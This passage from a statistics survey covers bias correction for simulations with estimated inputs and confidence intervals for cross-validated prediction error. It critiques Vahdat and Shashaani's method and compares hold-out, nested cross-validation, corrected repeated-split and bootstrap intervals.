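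An analyst can also change the inputs instead of the output. *Reducing and Calibrating for Input Model Bias in Computer Simulation*, by Morgan, Rhodes-Leader and Barton, recalibrates the fitted parameters to make the simulation's output less biased. If the fitted rates in the queue were 0.8 and 1, widening the gap between them from 0.2 to 0.218 would lower the output from 5 minutes to 4.59, which has the same effect as subtracting 0.41. This is convenient if the analyst wants to keep using the simulation.

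Using the same data to choose a decision and to evaluate it causes a related bias. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023) estimate the first-order part of this bias with a formula that avoids solving the optimisation problem again. In the regression example from the beginning, the average squared error on the training cases is 0.80σ², and a first-order correction adds 2 × (20/100)σ² = 0.40σ². This gives 1.20σ², close to the true expected risk of 1.25σ².

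### Vahdat and Shashaani's method

Vahdat and Shashaani wanted a correction that works for both simulation and machine learning and does not assume a family of input distributions. They write the output of a run on a resample F* as

Y(F*) = θ(F₀) + β + W + ε,

where β is the error from using F̂ instead of F₀, W is the further error from using F* instead of F̂, and ε is run-to-run noise. Their procedure has four steps:

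1. Draw B₁ resamples of m ≤ n observations and run the model R times on each.
2. For every run, draw B₂ pairs of deeper resamples, run the model on them, and use the outputs to estimate W and subtract it.
3. Estimate β from second-order influence functions and subtract it too.
4. Estimate the total variance, including the input variance and the extra variance from the bias corrections, and build an interval with a t multiplier.

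They first tried to estimate the bias of the average output directly, but the estimate varied too much, especially in machine learning. Correcting each output separately still adds variance, so they use control variates, which are quantities with known means that are correlated with the estimate. Subtracting a suitable multiple of a control variate reduces noise without changing the average. For the correction in step 2, the control variate is the difference between two independent runs on the same resample, and its mean is zero.

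They follow Lam and Qian's rule that m should be of order N^(1/3), where N = B₁RB₂ is the budget. They set RB₂ to the same order as m and B₂ to roughly the cube root of 3m. With a budget of 1,000, they use 50 resamples, five runs on each and four deeper pairs per run, which corresponds to an m of about 20.

Some details of steps 2 and 3 are doubtful. In step 2, the formula applies the second-level adjustment with the opposite sign from the iterated bootstrap. For the squared mean of the five service times, the same rule would lower the estimated bias from 2 to 1.6 instead of raising it to 2.4. Step 3 estimates h for each pair of observations from how often the two appear in the same resample. The proof that this estimate is unbiased treats h as the same for every pair and moves it outside a double sum. The proof fails because the remaining sum is always zero, since the counts in a resample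 add up to m. The paper also reports that the variance of the estimate grows like n⁵. It considers this acceptable because large samples have little bias, but the high variance makes step 3 hard to rely on for samples of moderate size.

### Scoring models on cases left out of training

In machine learning, the method also has to keep test cases out of the training data. Vahdat and Shashaani (2021), in *Non-Parametric Uncertainty Bias and Variance Estimation via Nested Bootstrapping and Influence Functions*, reverse the usual order of sampling. They draw a resample from the data, draw a test set from that resample with replacement, and train the model on the cases in the resample that are not in the test set. In a large dataset, each original case has about a 47% chance of being in a given test set and only about a 16% chance of being in the matching training set.

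Testing on so many cases makes the scores more stable but leaves very little data for training the models. In the regression example with 100 cases and 20 features, a training set would contain about 16 distinct cases, too few for least squares to have a unique solution. In the 2021 experiments, the average squared bias was 609 for this scheme and between 852 and 881 for four alternatives, including repeated cross-validation. However, these figures compare the models' predictions with the true responses, so they do not measure how accurately each scheme estimates prediction error.

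The later method combines test-first sampling with resamples of only m cases. If m is 20 and the test set is as large as the resample, about seven cases remain for training. A model trained on seven cases has a much higher expected error than one trained on 100, so the bias correction has to remove a large bias that the sampling scheme introduced. For the deeper resamples, the algorithm multiplies the sizes by m/n and (m/n)², or 0.2 and 0.04, which would give four cases in one and less than one case in the other. The experiments must therefore have used different sizes from those the description implies.

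### The inventory example

Vahdat and Shashaani's first demonstration uses the inventory system from earlier, with a policy of ordering up to 45 units whenever stock falls below 20. They subtract the average cost in the observed periods from the simulated cost and check whether the interval for the difference contains zero. The bias-corrected interval did better on this check than an interval that only adds the input variance. However, the check uses the observed cost, which is an average over a finite sample, not the expected cost θ(F₀).

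The second demonstration compares order-up-to levels of 40, 45, 50 and 55. The conventional intervals did not rank these levels correctly by true expected cost, and adding the input variance helped but was not enough. Vahdat and Shashaani report that the bias-corrected intervals ranked all four correctly with ten periods of demand data, and more clearly with 50 periods.

This is encouraging for choosing between policies, but each comparison uses only one data set, so it cannot measure coverage. The manuscript is also inconsistent about which policy is best. Level 40 is the cheapest according to the expected costs quoted earlier, but one caption labels the second policy, 45, as the optimum. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from correcting finite-sample bias. Vahdat and Shashaani observe that the conventional method did not necessarily improve with more data, which they attribute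 to a mismatch between the fitted and actual demand distributions. Such an error does not shrink like 1/n, and they leave its correction to future research.

### The regression experiment

Their main test estimates the squared prediction error of a linear regression from 100 observations. The true response is a linear, polynomial or more complex function of three gamma-distributed features, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 3 or 6. The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals over 100 replications, with average half-widths in parentheses.

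| Method | Linear, low noise | Linear, high noise | Polynomial, low noise | Polynomial, high noise | Complex, low noise | Complex, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-corrected, optimised budget | 100% (0.6) | 100% (2.8) | 40% (1.0) | 27% (10.7) | 93% (0.8) | 95% (6.0) |
| Bias-corrected, equal budget split | 93% (0.6) | 93% (5.3) | 33% (1.5) | 27% (13.7) | 90% (0.7) | 93% (6.2) |
| Same, without control variates | 83% (0.7) | 83% (6.0) | 33% (1.7) | 10% (15.6) | 30% (0.8) | 90% (7.5) |
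| Nested bootstrap variance | 70% (0.3) | 70% (2.3) | 36% (1.0) | 10% (9.2) | 40% (0.6) | 20% (5.4) |
| Influence-function variance | 100% (2.4) | 10% (7.2) | 0% (2.6) | 0% (7.9) | 0% (2.5) | 0% (7.7) |
| Leave-one-out bootstrap | 15% (0.6) | 0% (1.8) | 0% (19.4) | 0% (19.9) | 5% (0.6) | 2% (2.7) |
| Repeated cross-validation | 10% (0.3) | 5% (1.3) | 0% (7.2) | 0% (7.7) | 2% (0.4) | 3% (1.4) |

The optimised version has between 93% and 100% coverage on four of the six tasks, while repeated cross-validation never exceeds 10%. Even the optimised version does badly on the polynomial tasks, where the response has a long upper tail. The theory and the reported interval widths both give reasons to doubt that bias correction makes as large a difference as these results suggest.

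### Can the interval have 95% coverage?

Vahdat and Shashaani prove that coverage approaches 95% as the computing budget N grows, even if the sample size n stays fixed. But in that case the centre of the interval converges to a number that depends only on the data. This number differs from θ(F₀) by a random amount with a standard deviation of about V, which only more data can reduce.

The interval does not allow for this error. Its variance estimate includes the full input variance V², as it should, but the formula then divides the whole estimate by B₁R − 1. With 50 resamples of five runs, the divisor is 249. If the variance estimate is close to V², the half-width is

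1.97V/√249 ≈ 0.125V,

and coverage is about 10%, even if the bias correction is perfect. With 1,000 runs it would be about 5%, and with unlimited runs the interval shrinks to a point. Small resamples inflate the variance estimate by a factor of about n/m, which makes the interval somewhat wider but does not stop it from shrinking.

The proof wrongly applies the central limit theorem to the runs as if they scattered around θ(F₀), when they scatter around a value determined by F̂, as in the conventional interval that this method was meant to improve. For the same reason, the estimated bias does not converge to β as the budget grows, since β is the error θ(F̂) − θ(F₀), which cannot be computed from the sample. The proof that the corrected estimate has a bias of order 1/n³ also contains error terms of order 1/B₂ and 1/R, which matter far more than 1/n³ when B₂ = 4 and R = 5.

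Removing the division would give a more sensible interval, with a half-width of about 1.96√(V̂² + s²), where s² is the remaining variance from noise and the bias correction. Its coverage should approach 95% as both n and the budget grow, but at a fixed n it would still be approximate, as the busy queue shows. The published experiment does not test this interval. The manuscript's third version keeps the same formula and results.

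### Problems with the reported coverage

The reported half-widths are too small for the reported coverage. On the low-noise linear task, the noise variance is 9. Even an analyst who observed the 100 noise terms directly would estimate this variance with a standard error of 9 × √(2/100) = 1.27, so a 95% interval for the prediction error needs a half-width of about 2.5. A half-width of 0.6 should give at most about 36% coverage, not the reported 100%. On the high-noise task, the half-width of 2.8 should give at most about 42%.

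A likely explanation is that the replications did not all use new data. The paper reports 100 replications but does not specify whether each drew a new sample of 100 observations. If they all resampled the same data set, the table measures how often the computation gives a similar answer, and a method does well if its answer for that data set happens to be near the true value.

The half-widths also do not match the described noise. In a correctly specified linear regression, prediction errors are proportional to the noise, so doubling its standard deviation should quadruple every method's half-width, but in the table the half-widths for the linear tasks grow by factors of 3 to almost 9. In the complex tasks, the response includes 5/√z₁, and the feature z₁ is close to zero often enough that the squared prediction error has infinite variance, whereas the proof assumes finite variance.

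The comparison was also unfair to cross-validation. Its coverage was only 5% to 10% on the linear tasks because the intervals were far too narrow. Bias cannot explain this, since with three features, training on 90 cases instead of 100 raises the expected error by only about half a percent. Treating the 1,000 fold errors from 100 repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation as independent would give half-widths of about 0.25 and 1.0, close to the reported 0.3 and 1.3. But the repetitions all reuse the same 100 cases, and an ordinary interval based on those cases would have half-widths of about 2.5 and 10.

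The nested bootstrap intervals have half-widths of 0.3 and 2.3 on the same tasks, so they cannot include the full input variance either, although the method is meant to include it. The bias-corrected method also used more computing. Each run requires one fit of its own and two for each of the four deeper pairs, for a total of 50 × 5 × 9 = 2,250 fits, while the other methods used 1,000. Vahdat and Shashaani acknowledge that their budget leaves out the computing needed to build models.

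## Intervals for the expected performance of a learning algorithm

An analyst can produce any number of test scores by repeatedly splitting one data set, but all the scores share whatever is unusual about that data set. The methods in this section try to measure that shared error.

### Why scores from repeated splits are dependent

Suppose an analyst randomly splits her n cases J times. Each time, she trains a model on n₁ cases, tests it on the other n₂ and records the average loss as a score. Any two training sets share most of their cases, and cases used to test one model are also used to train another. If the responses in her sample are unusually noisy, nearly all her scores will be too high.

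The conventional standard error is S/√J, where S is the standard deviation of the scores from J splits. It shrinks towards zero as the analyst adds splits, even though she has collected no new data. In the regression example with 100 cases and 20 features, scores from different 90/10 splits of one data set have a standard deviation of about 0.55σ². Even the average over all possible splits has an error of about 0.20σ² as an estimate of the expected risk R₉₀.

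| Splits | Conventional standard error | True standard error | Coverage of the nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17σ² | 0.27σ² | 80% |
| 100 | 0.06σ² | 0.21σ² | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0.02σ² | 0.20σ² | 14% |

Extra splits, like extra runs in a simulation with estimated inputs, can remove only part of the variance. O'Connell and Speiser call this part split noise and the rest sampling variance. If an analyst repeats K-fold cross-validation with new random folds, the spread of the results measures only split noise, so it is a poor guide to how far the estimate is from the expected risk.

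### The variance of one cross-validation run

In one run of K-fold cross-validation, each case is in the test set once and has one loss, e₁ to eₙ. The estimate R̂ is their average. By symmetry, the covariances between the losses depend on only three numbers:

- a₁ is the variance of a single loss;
- a₂ is the covariance of two losses in the same fold, which come from the same model;
- a₃ is the covariance of two losses in different folds.

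Adding up all the pairs gives

Var(R̂) = [a₁ + (n/K − 1)a₂ + (n − n/K)a₃]/n.

The usual standard error is based only on a₁/n. The covariances a₂ and a₃ are small, but there are many pairs. If each covariance is 1% of a₁, together they double the variance for a sample of 100.

Bates and colleagues give an example with 90 cases, 1,000 features and a logistic regression with a lasso penalty, which sets most coefficients to zero. The true variance was 2.65 times the usual estimate. Nominal 90% intervals missed the model's risk 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to miss it only 10% of the time.

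An obvious remedy would be to estimate a₂ and a₃ from the n losses, but Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator based on these losses is unbiased for Var(R̂) under every distribution. It is enough to consider estimators that are quadratic in the losses and treat all cases and folds alike. These have the form

b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + b₃s₃,

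where s₁ is the average squared loss, s₂ the average product of two losses in the same fold, and s₃ the average product of two losses in different folds. If μ is the expected loss, the three averages have expectations a₁ + μ², a₂ + μ² and a₃ + μ². To match Var(R̂) whatever the values of a₁, a₂ and a₃, the coefficients must be 1/n, (n/K − 1)/n and (n − n/K)/n. To remove μ², they must add up to zero. But these three coefficients always add up to one, so no choice meets both requirements.

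Bengio and Grandvalet's analysis uses the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which also help explain the result intuitively. The losses within folds provide n − K comparisons, and the fold averages provide another K − 1. These comparisons can be used to estimate two combinations of a₁, a₂ and a₃. The variance of R̂ depends on a third combination, and the only information about that combination is R̂ itself, a single number with an unknown mean.

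The theorem does not rule out good intervals. An analyst can fit more models, assume that the algorithm is stable, or accept an estimator with a small bias.

### Where the covariances come from

O'Connell and Speiser's 2026 theory traces the covariances to the two ways in which a case affects the estimate, through its own loss and through the models it helps to train. As before, σ_V² and σ_T² are the variances of these two influences and γ is their covariance. With m training cases per model, and for algorithms whose losses respond almost linearly to individual training cases,

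a₂ ≈ σ_T²/m and a₃ ≈ σ_T²(n − 2n/K)/m² + 2γ/m.

Two losses in the same fold covary because they come from the same model. Losses in different folds covary because their models share training cases and because each case helps to train the other's model. These covariances, weighted as in the variance formula, add (σ_T² + 2γ)/n to the variance for every K.

To a first approximation, the number of folds does not affect the variance as long as the algorithm behaves similarly at the different training sizes. This contradicts the common belief that more folds raise the variance because the training sets overlap more. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which uses n folds, has no split noise. It also has the smallest variance of any K-fold scheme if the sampling variance does not rise with the training size, which is usually true but not guaranteed.

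Random splits are less efficient than folds because they test some cases several times and others never. If p is the share of cases used for training and q = 1 − p, J random splits add

[(p/q)σ_V² + (q/p)σ_T² − 2γ]/(nJ)

to the variance. With ten random 90/10 splits, about 35% of the cases never appear in a test set, and the first term alone adds 0.9σ_V²/n. Ten-fold cross-validation fits the same number of models without this penalty.

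The results differ for the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Ordinary K-fold cross-validation compares only pairs in the same fold, so using more folds reduces the number of pairs compared and adds noise from the random split. Testing every combination of a positive fold and a negative fold removes this noise but requires K² fits.

The underlying variance formula is exact at every sample size for schemes with a fixed training size. O'Connell and Speiser checked approximations based on it against simulations with a kernel smoother, which predicts from a weighted average of nearby cases. In 51 combinations of metric, scheme and sample size, the measured variance was between 0.99 and 1.06 times the predicted variance.

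They also prove that the estimate is approximately normal in large samples, so an interval based on a consistent estimate of the full variance has asymptotically correct coverage of Rₘ. They leave a practical estimator for complex algorithms to future work. For now, the theory is most useful for checking which parts of the variance existing intervals include.

### Hold-out intervals

The hold-out method avoids dependence by splitting the data only once. If s is the standard deviation of the n₂ test losses, the 95% interval is

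R̂ ± 1.96s/√n₂.

The central limit theorem guarantees the coverage of an interval computed from a large held-out test sample, but only for the risk of the model trained on the other n₁ cases. The interval does not account for training uncertainty.

Many analysts then refit the model to all n cases and keep the hold-out interval. Bates and colleagues show that, as an interval for the expected risk, it omits the variance of the risk between training samples and the squared difference between the expected risks at the two training sizes. They consider this shortfall too small to be a major concern in practice. The small test set is a more serious disadvantage. In most of their simulations, which held out 20% of the cases, the hold-out intervals were about twice as wide as standard cross-validation intervals.

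### Correcting for the overlap between splits

Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, object that most significance tests in machine learning ignore the variability due to the choice of training set. Their best-known correction keeps the J random splits but replaces 1/J in the variance with a larger factor. The interval is

R̂ ± t_{J−1} S√(1/J + n₂/n₁),

where t_{J−1} is the 97.5% quantile of the t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom.

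The correction assumes that every pair of scores has the same correlation ρ. If each score has variance v, the average of J scores has variance v[ρ + (1 − ρ)/J], but S² estimates only v(1 − ρ). The variance of the average is therefore estimated by S²[1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)]. Nadeau and Bengio set ρ to n₂/n, the share of cases in the test set, so ρ/(1 − ρ) equals n₂/n₁.

With ten 90/10 splits, the corrected interval is 1.45 times as wide as the uncorrected one. With 100 splits it is 3.5 times as wide, because the uncorrected interval keeps shrinking as splits are added. The corrected standard error cannot fall below S√(n₂/n₁), which is S/3 for 90/10 splits.

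The correction accounts for training uncertainty only through the assumed correlation, and there is no general proof of coverage. O'Connell and Speiser show that the correction is exact to a first approximation only if 2pγ = (q − p)σ_T². The condition holds in large samples when the algorithm minimises the same smooth loss that the analyst reports, because γ and σ_T² are then both close to zero. Otherwise the interval can be too narrow or too wide. In the regression example with many splits, the corrected standard error is about 0.18σ² when it should be about 0.20σ², so coverage is about 93%.

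Nadeau and Bengio's other method divides the data into two halves, computes a repeated-split estimate from each, and uses half the squared difference between the estimates as the variance. The analyst repeats this for several random divisions and averages the results. The halves share no cases, so the difference between their estimates reflects both training and test variation. But the method estimates the variance for n/2 cases, which is about twice the variance for n. The interval is therefore at least 1.4 times as wide as necessary, which is why Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues list the method as "conservative".

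Dietterich's 5 × 2 method, designed to compare two algorithms, also uses differences between halves. It repeats two-fold cross-validation five times, but its interval is centred on the score of one of the ten models, and each model trains on only half of the data.

### Cross-validation intervals with proofs of coverage

Bayle and colleagues' interval is the standard one,

R̂ ± 1.96s/√n,

where s² is either the variance of all n losses or the average of the variances within the folds. Their proof that it has asymptotically exact coverage of the K-fold test error R̄ requires that replacing one training case barely changes the loss on a new case, after subtracting the model's average loss.

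The formula includes only σ_V², so it omits training uncertainty. For the expected risk Rₘ, the interval is too narrow if σ_T² + 2γ is positive and too wide if it is negative. When O'Connell and Speiser evaluated their kernel smoother with the Brier score, σ_T² + 2γ made up 45% of the leading variance. A nominal 95% interval that omits these terms would cover Rₘ only about 85% of the time.

Austern and Zhou's replace-one method does include the training terms. As Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues describe it, the analyst

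1. divides the data into two halves and cross-validates on the first half;
2. replaces the first case in that half with the first case from the other half and cross-validates again;
3. restores the original case and does the same for each of the other n/2 − 1 cases;
4. calculates σ̂² as n/4 times the sum of the squared changes in the estimate.

The interval is R̂ ± 1.96σ̂/√n, where R̂ is computed from all n cases. Replacing a case changes both the loss on that case and the models trained on it, so σ̂² estimates σ_V² + σ_T² + 2γ. Under stability conditions, Austern and Zhou prove that the interval's coverage of Rₘ is asymptotically exact.

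Their published formula omitted a factor of 1/√2 from the standard error. Bates and colleagues had found that the intervals were about 1.4 times wider than expected, and Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues corrected the formula. The method's main drawback is computing time, since it requires 5,020 model fits for 1,000 cases and ten folds.

### Nested cross-validation

Bates and colleagues estimate the error of cross-validation by checking its results against cases that it has not used. Suppose the analyst sets one fold aside, cross-validates on the others and trains a model on all of them. She can't observe this model's risk, but its average loss on the fold she set aside equals the risk plus independent test noise. Therefore

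E(estimate − risk)² = E(estimate − held-out loss)² − E(held-out loss − risk)².

Nested cross-validation measures both terms on the right. For each fold, the analyst

1. cross-validates on the other K − 1 folds to get an inner estimate;
2. trains one model on those K − 1 folds and averages its losses on the fold she set aside;
3. records a, the squared difference between the two results, and b, the variance of the held-out losses divided by their number.

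She repeats this for many random divisions into folds and subtracts the average b from the average a. In the regression example, a averages about 0.4σ⁴, of which roughly 85% is test noise. Because the difference is small and both averages are noisy, Bates and colleagues use 200 random divisions. This requires about 1,000 times as many fits as ordinary cross-validation, but their example with 1,000 features ran in about ten seconds on a personal computer.

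The analyst then multiplies the mean squared error by (K − 1)/K because she estimated it from fewer than n cases. She keeps its square root between s/√n and √K times that value, which also prevents a negative variance. Finally, she corrects the interval's centre for the smaller training sets by comparing the inner estimates with ordinary cross-validation, assuming that the expected risk changes in proportion to 1/n.

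Training uncertainty enters through a, which reflects variation in both the inner models and the risk of the model trained on all K − 1 folds. Bates and colleagues prove that the average of a − b is an unbiased estimate of the mean squared error of (K − 1)-fold cross-validation on n(K − 1)/K cases. This result is consistent with Bengio and Grandvalet's theorem because the procedure fits many more models and measures the error around the risk. There is no proof that the final interval has correct coverage.

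The table shows how often nominal 90% intervals covered the expected risk in simulations. The last column compares the average widths of the nested and standard intervals. The last three rows use small samples from real data sets.

| Task | Standard | Nested | Hold-out, then refit | Nested width / standard width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 100 cases, 20 features, lower-noise setting | 88% | 95% | 82% | 1.47 |
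| Lasso logistic regression, 90 cases, 1,000 features | 70% | 86% | 80% | 1.53 |
| Same, with correlated features | 69% | 84% | 82% | 1.80 |
| Lasso linear regression, 100 cases, 500 features | 70% | 92% | 83% | 1.89 |
| Crime rates, 50 communities | 76% | 88% | 62% | 2.82 |
| Crime rates, 100 communities | 86% | 95% | 75% | 1.46 |
| Crop type, 50 cases | 81% | 89% | 67% | 1.21 |

Nested intervals had coverage closer to 90% than standard intervals in every row except the first and the crime data with 100 communities, where they covered too often. The hold-out intervals for the 50 communities used only ten test cases. When they missed the true value, they almost always fell entirely below it, as expected when a few large errors dominate the average and a small test set often contains none of them.

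For ordinary least squares with 20 features, standard intervals had poor coverage until there were about 400 cases, while nested intervals worked at every sample size, though they covered somewhat too often in the smallest samples. *Confidence intervals for the Cox model test error from cross-validation* (2022) reports similar results for Cox models, which predict survival times. Standard intervals were too narrow, while nested ones reached the nominal level but needed many repetitions to do so when there were more features than cases. Neither work establishes exactly when the standard interval is good enough.

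The nested interval's width reflects the cross-validation estimate's error around the model's risk, which is not always larger than its error around the expected risk. With a lasso penalty, the estimate and the model's risk can be positively correlated, which brings them closer together. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* found a correlation of 0.40 in a test with 90 cases and 1,000 features. Nominal 95% nested intervals covered the model's risk 93.9% of the time and the expected risk of models trained on 80 cases 91.2% of the time.

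### Out-of-bag and .632+ intervals

The out-of-bag method trains a model on each of B bootstrap samples and tests it on the cases that the sample left out. Let Lᵢ be the average loss on case i over the samples that left it out. The estimate L̄ is the average of these values. Efron and Tibshirani's standard error is the square root of D₁² + … + Dₙ², where

Dᵢ = (2 + 1/(n − 1))(Lᵢ − L̄)/n + Σ_b(Nᵢ_b − N̄ᵢ)q_b/Mᵢ.

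Here Nᵢ_b is the number of times sample b contains case i, N̄ᵢ is its average over samples, q_b is the total loss on the cases left out of sample b, divided by n, and Mᵢ is the number of samples that left out case i. The first term measures the effect of the case's own loss. The second measures whether models trained on more copies of the case tend to have higher losses, much as Lam and Qian estimate influences in a simulation. The interval therefore accounts for training uncertainty without a second level of resampling.

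The interval is centred too high, because training on fewer distinct cases raises the expected error. In the regression example, the error rises to at least 1.48σ², which is more than one standard error of the cross-validation estimate above the correct 1.25σ².

The .632+ method offsets this bias by averaging the out-of-bag error with the apparent error, which is the full model's error on its own training cases. The out-of-bag error gets the weight

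w = 0.632/(1 − 0.368r), with r = (out-of-bag error − apparent error)/(no-information error − apparent error).

The no-information error is the average loss over all pairings of predictions with responses, so r measures how badly the model overfits. If r is near zero, the regression estimate is about 0.632 × 1.48σ² + 0.368 × 0.80σ² = 1.23σ², close to the correct 1.25σ². If the labels are coin flips and the algorithm copies the label of the nearest training case, the apparent error is zero and the bootstrap and no-information errors are both 50%. Then r and w are both 1, and the estimate is the correct 50%, whereas a fixed weight of 0.632 would give 32%.

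The standard error of the .632+ estimate is the out-of-bag standard error multiplied by the ratio of the .632+ estimate to the out-of-bag estimate. This rescaling treats the weight w as fixed, although w also varies between samples.

### Intervals from bootstrap quantiles

Three other methods use the quantiles of resampled errors. Bootstrap case cross-validation, from Jiang and colleagues, draws bootstrap samples and removes all copies of one case at a time from each, which prevents the leak between training and test data described earlier. It trains on the remaining cases and tests on the removed case, weighting the loss by the number of copies. The interval runs from the 2.5% to the 97.5% quantile of the resulting estimates. The analyst can shift the interval by the difference between the average resampled estimate and ordinary leave-one-out cross-validation to correct for the smaller number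 of distinct training cases. The interval accounts for training uncertainty because every bootstrap sample produces new models, but 1,000 samples of 100 cases take about 63,000 fits.

Noma and colleagues' location-shifted bootstrap needs much less computation. It trains a model on each bootstrap sample and tests it on that same sample, takes the quantiles of these apparent errors, and shifts them by the difference between the full sample's apparent error and its .632+ estimate. The shift corrects the interval's centre, but the method assumes that apparent errors vary as much as the corrected estimate. In the regression example, the apparent error has a standard deviation of about 0.13σ² and the .632+ estimate about 0.19σ². If the bootstrap reproduced the apparent error's standard deviation exactly, 95% intervals would have about 80% coverage.

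The two-stage bootstrap avoids that assumption by computing a complete .632+ estimate, with its own inner bootstrap, for every outer bootstrap sample. The quantiles of these estimates then reflect both training and test variation. But the outer sample contains repeated cases, so in the inner bootstrap a model can be trained on one copy of a case and tested on another. Unless the software tracks copies, this affects about 47% of the test cases and makes the estimated errors too low.

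### Bootstrapping the cross-validation estimate

Resampling the cases and repeating the whole cross-validation each time has the same problem. In a linear regression with 90 cases and ten features, *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* found that the leak made the resampled estimates 0.8 standard deviations too low on average. This method would also take at least 80,000 fits, for 400 bootstrap samples with 200 random splits each.

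The paper's alternative divides the original cases into training and test sets first, then weights each case by the number of times it appears in the bootstrap sample, so no case can be in both sets. It also makes the training sets somewhat larger to compensate for the cases with zero weight. The variance estimate σ̂² is the analysis-of-variance estimator from the nested bootstrap, with random splits in place of simulation runs. The best number of splits per bootstrap sample is again the variance between splits divided by the variance between samples. This is about 20 in this example, so 400 samples require only 8,000 fits. The interval is R̂ ± 1.96σ̂.

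Each bootstrap sample changes the models as well as the test losses, so the bootstrap variance includes training uncertainty. The paper outlines a proof that R̂ is approximately normal and that the bootstrap estimates its variance consistently. The proof assumes that the fitted model is approximately an average of contributions from individual cases and that the expected loss changes smoothly with the model. According to O'Connell and Speiser, σ̂² includes all the first-order terms but omits higher-order terms and the noise that random splitting adds to an estimate based on only a few splits.

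In the simulations, 95% intervals for the expected risk at 80 training cases covered the true value 97.7% of the time with ten features, and 99.4% of the time with 1,000 features and a lasso penalty. Bootstrap samples contain fewer distinct cases than the original data, which makes their estimates vary too much. Reducing the estimated variance to correct for this lowered coverage to 93.3% and 97.9%.

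With only 20 bootstrap samples and 25 splits of each (500 fits in total), coverage with ten features fell to 89.8% because σ̂ was imprecise. The paper corrects for this by resampling the 20 groups of results, recalculating σ̂ each time, and using the variation in σ̂ to choose a multiplier larger than 1.96. The correction needs no new fits. It raised coverage to 98.4% and widened the intervals by 11% to 37%, depending on the training size.

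An analyst can avoid refitting by resampling only the predictions from one cross-validation run. *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017) does this to correct the optimistic bias from choosing the best of several model configurations. The method repeatedly chooses the best configuration on resampled predictions and measures that configuration's error on the predictions left out. This accounts for variation in the choice of configuration but not for the remaining training uncertainty, because the fitted models never change.

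The table gives the approximate number of fits for 100 cases and, where relevant, ten folds. B is the number of bootstrap samples.

| Method | Fits | Training uncertainty in the width | Coverage result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-out | 1 | No | Risk of the model trained on n₁ cases |
| Corrected repeated splits | J | Through an assumed correlation | None |
| Standard cross-validation | 10 | No | K-fold test error, for stable algorithms |
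| Replace-one | 520 | Yes | Rₘ, for stable algorithms |
| Nested cross-validation | 10,000 | Yes | None for the interval |
| Out-of-bag or .632+ | B | Yes | None |
| Bootstrap case cross-validation | 63B | Yes | None |
| Location-shifted bootstrap | 2B | Only as it affects apparent error | None |
| Two-stage bootstrap | B times the number of inner samples | Yes | None |
| Weighted bootstrap of cross-validation | 8,000 | Yes | Rₘ, under smoothness conditions (outline proof) |

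## Coverage measured on machine-learning tasks

Most interval methods for prediction error have no proof of coverage for the target that analysts usually want, so the evidence for them comes mainly from experiments. The results depend heavily on which algorithms researchers retrain and what they treat as the true error.

### Thirteen methods on nineteen tasks

Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues needed data sources large enough to supply many separate samples. From most sources they drew 500 samples of each size, with up to 10,000 cases per sample, and kept another 100,000 cases to measure the risk of each trained model. They used the average of the 500 risks as the expected risk. This takes 5.1 million cases per source, and they found only one suitable public data set, a physics simulation of Higgs bosons. They generated the other 18 sources themselves: eight from artificial formulas, three from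 the correlations in medical data, and seven by fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 to imitate the rows of real tables.

The comparison started with 30 versions of the 13 methods, applied to four types of algorithm: linear or logistic regression, its ridge-penalised form, decision trees and random forests. A version qualified for closer study if its average coverage was at least 85% and its median width was at most eight standard deviations of the estimate, which is about twice the ideal width for a 95% interval.

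The out-of-bag, .632+, location-shifted and two-stage bootstraps and the replace-one method did not qualify. The location-shifted bootstrap may have failed because it bases the width of its interval on how much the apparent error varies between resamples. A random forest predicts its own training labels almost perfectly, so its apparent error is close to zero in every resample and the interval has almost no width. The researchers ran the two-stage bootstrap with at most 200 outer resamples, instead of the recommended 1,000 or 2,000, to limit computation, so the result applies to a reduced version of the method. Bootstrap case cross-validation gave intervals narrow enough to qualify, but the researchers dropped it because it needs more than 30,000 fits for 500 cases and was not outstanding with 100.

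The table shows how the remaining methods performed.

| Method | Model fits | Coverage at a nominal 95% | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-out, 90/10 split | 1 | About 91% on average | Much wider than the next two |
| Standard cross-validation | 5 or 10 | Somewhat too low; worst for decision trees with many folds | Narrow |
| Corrected repeated splits, 25 splits of 90/10 | 25 | Close to 95% | Narrow |
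| Conservative method, 10 divisions into halves | 105 | Close to 95% | Somewhat wider |
| Nested cross-validation, 3 repetitions | 75 | Close to 95% for simple algorithms, lower for tuned neural networks | Unstable |
| Nested cross-validation, 25 repetitions | 625 | Close to 95% with 100 or 500 cases | Slightly too wide |
| 5 × 2 cross-validation | 10 | 90% for small random forests, falling sharply with more data | Not studied further |

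Hold-out intervals cover too little partly because the test sets are small. With 100 cases, a 90/10 split leaves ten for testing, and a classifier with a 10% error rate makes no mistakes in 35% of such tests, which gives an interval of zero width. The 5 × 2 method fails for random forests because it trains on half of the data, and random forests keep improving with more. Even for the other algorithms, its coverage settled near 95% only from about 5,000 cases.

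For samples of up to about 100 cases, Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues recommend nested cross-validation with at least 25 repetitions of five folds, or the conservative method with 25 divisions and at least ten splits of each half. For larger samples, they recommend corrected repeated splits, with at least 25 splits and 90% of the cases used for training. An alternative, the conservative method with ten divisions, gives slightly more accurate coverage but somewhat wider intervals.

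Corrected repeated splits are recommended even though the correction relies on an assumed correlation and has no general proof. Their coverage held up as samples grew, while standard cross-validation lost coverage for algorithms that were still improving. For decision trees at 10,000 cases, however, the coverage of corrected repeated splits fell as the number of splits increased.

### Tasks on which every method failed

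These averages leave out three of the 19 tasks, all regressions, because every method had poor coverage on them. In one, the features are unrelated to the response, which includes the exponential of a normal variable, so a few cases have enormous squared errors. Most small samples contain none of these cases, so the estimated error and its standard error are both too low, and resampling cannot add the missing cases.

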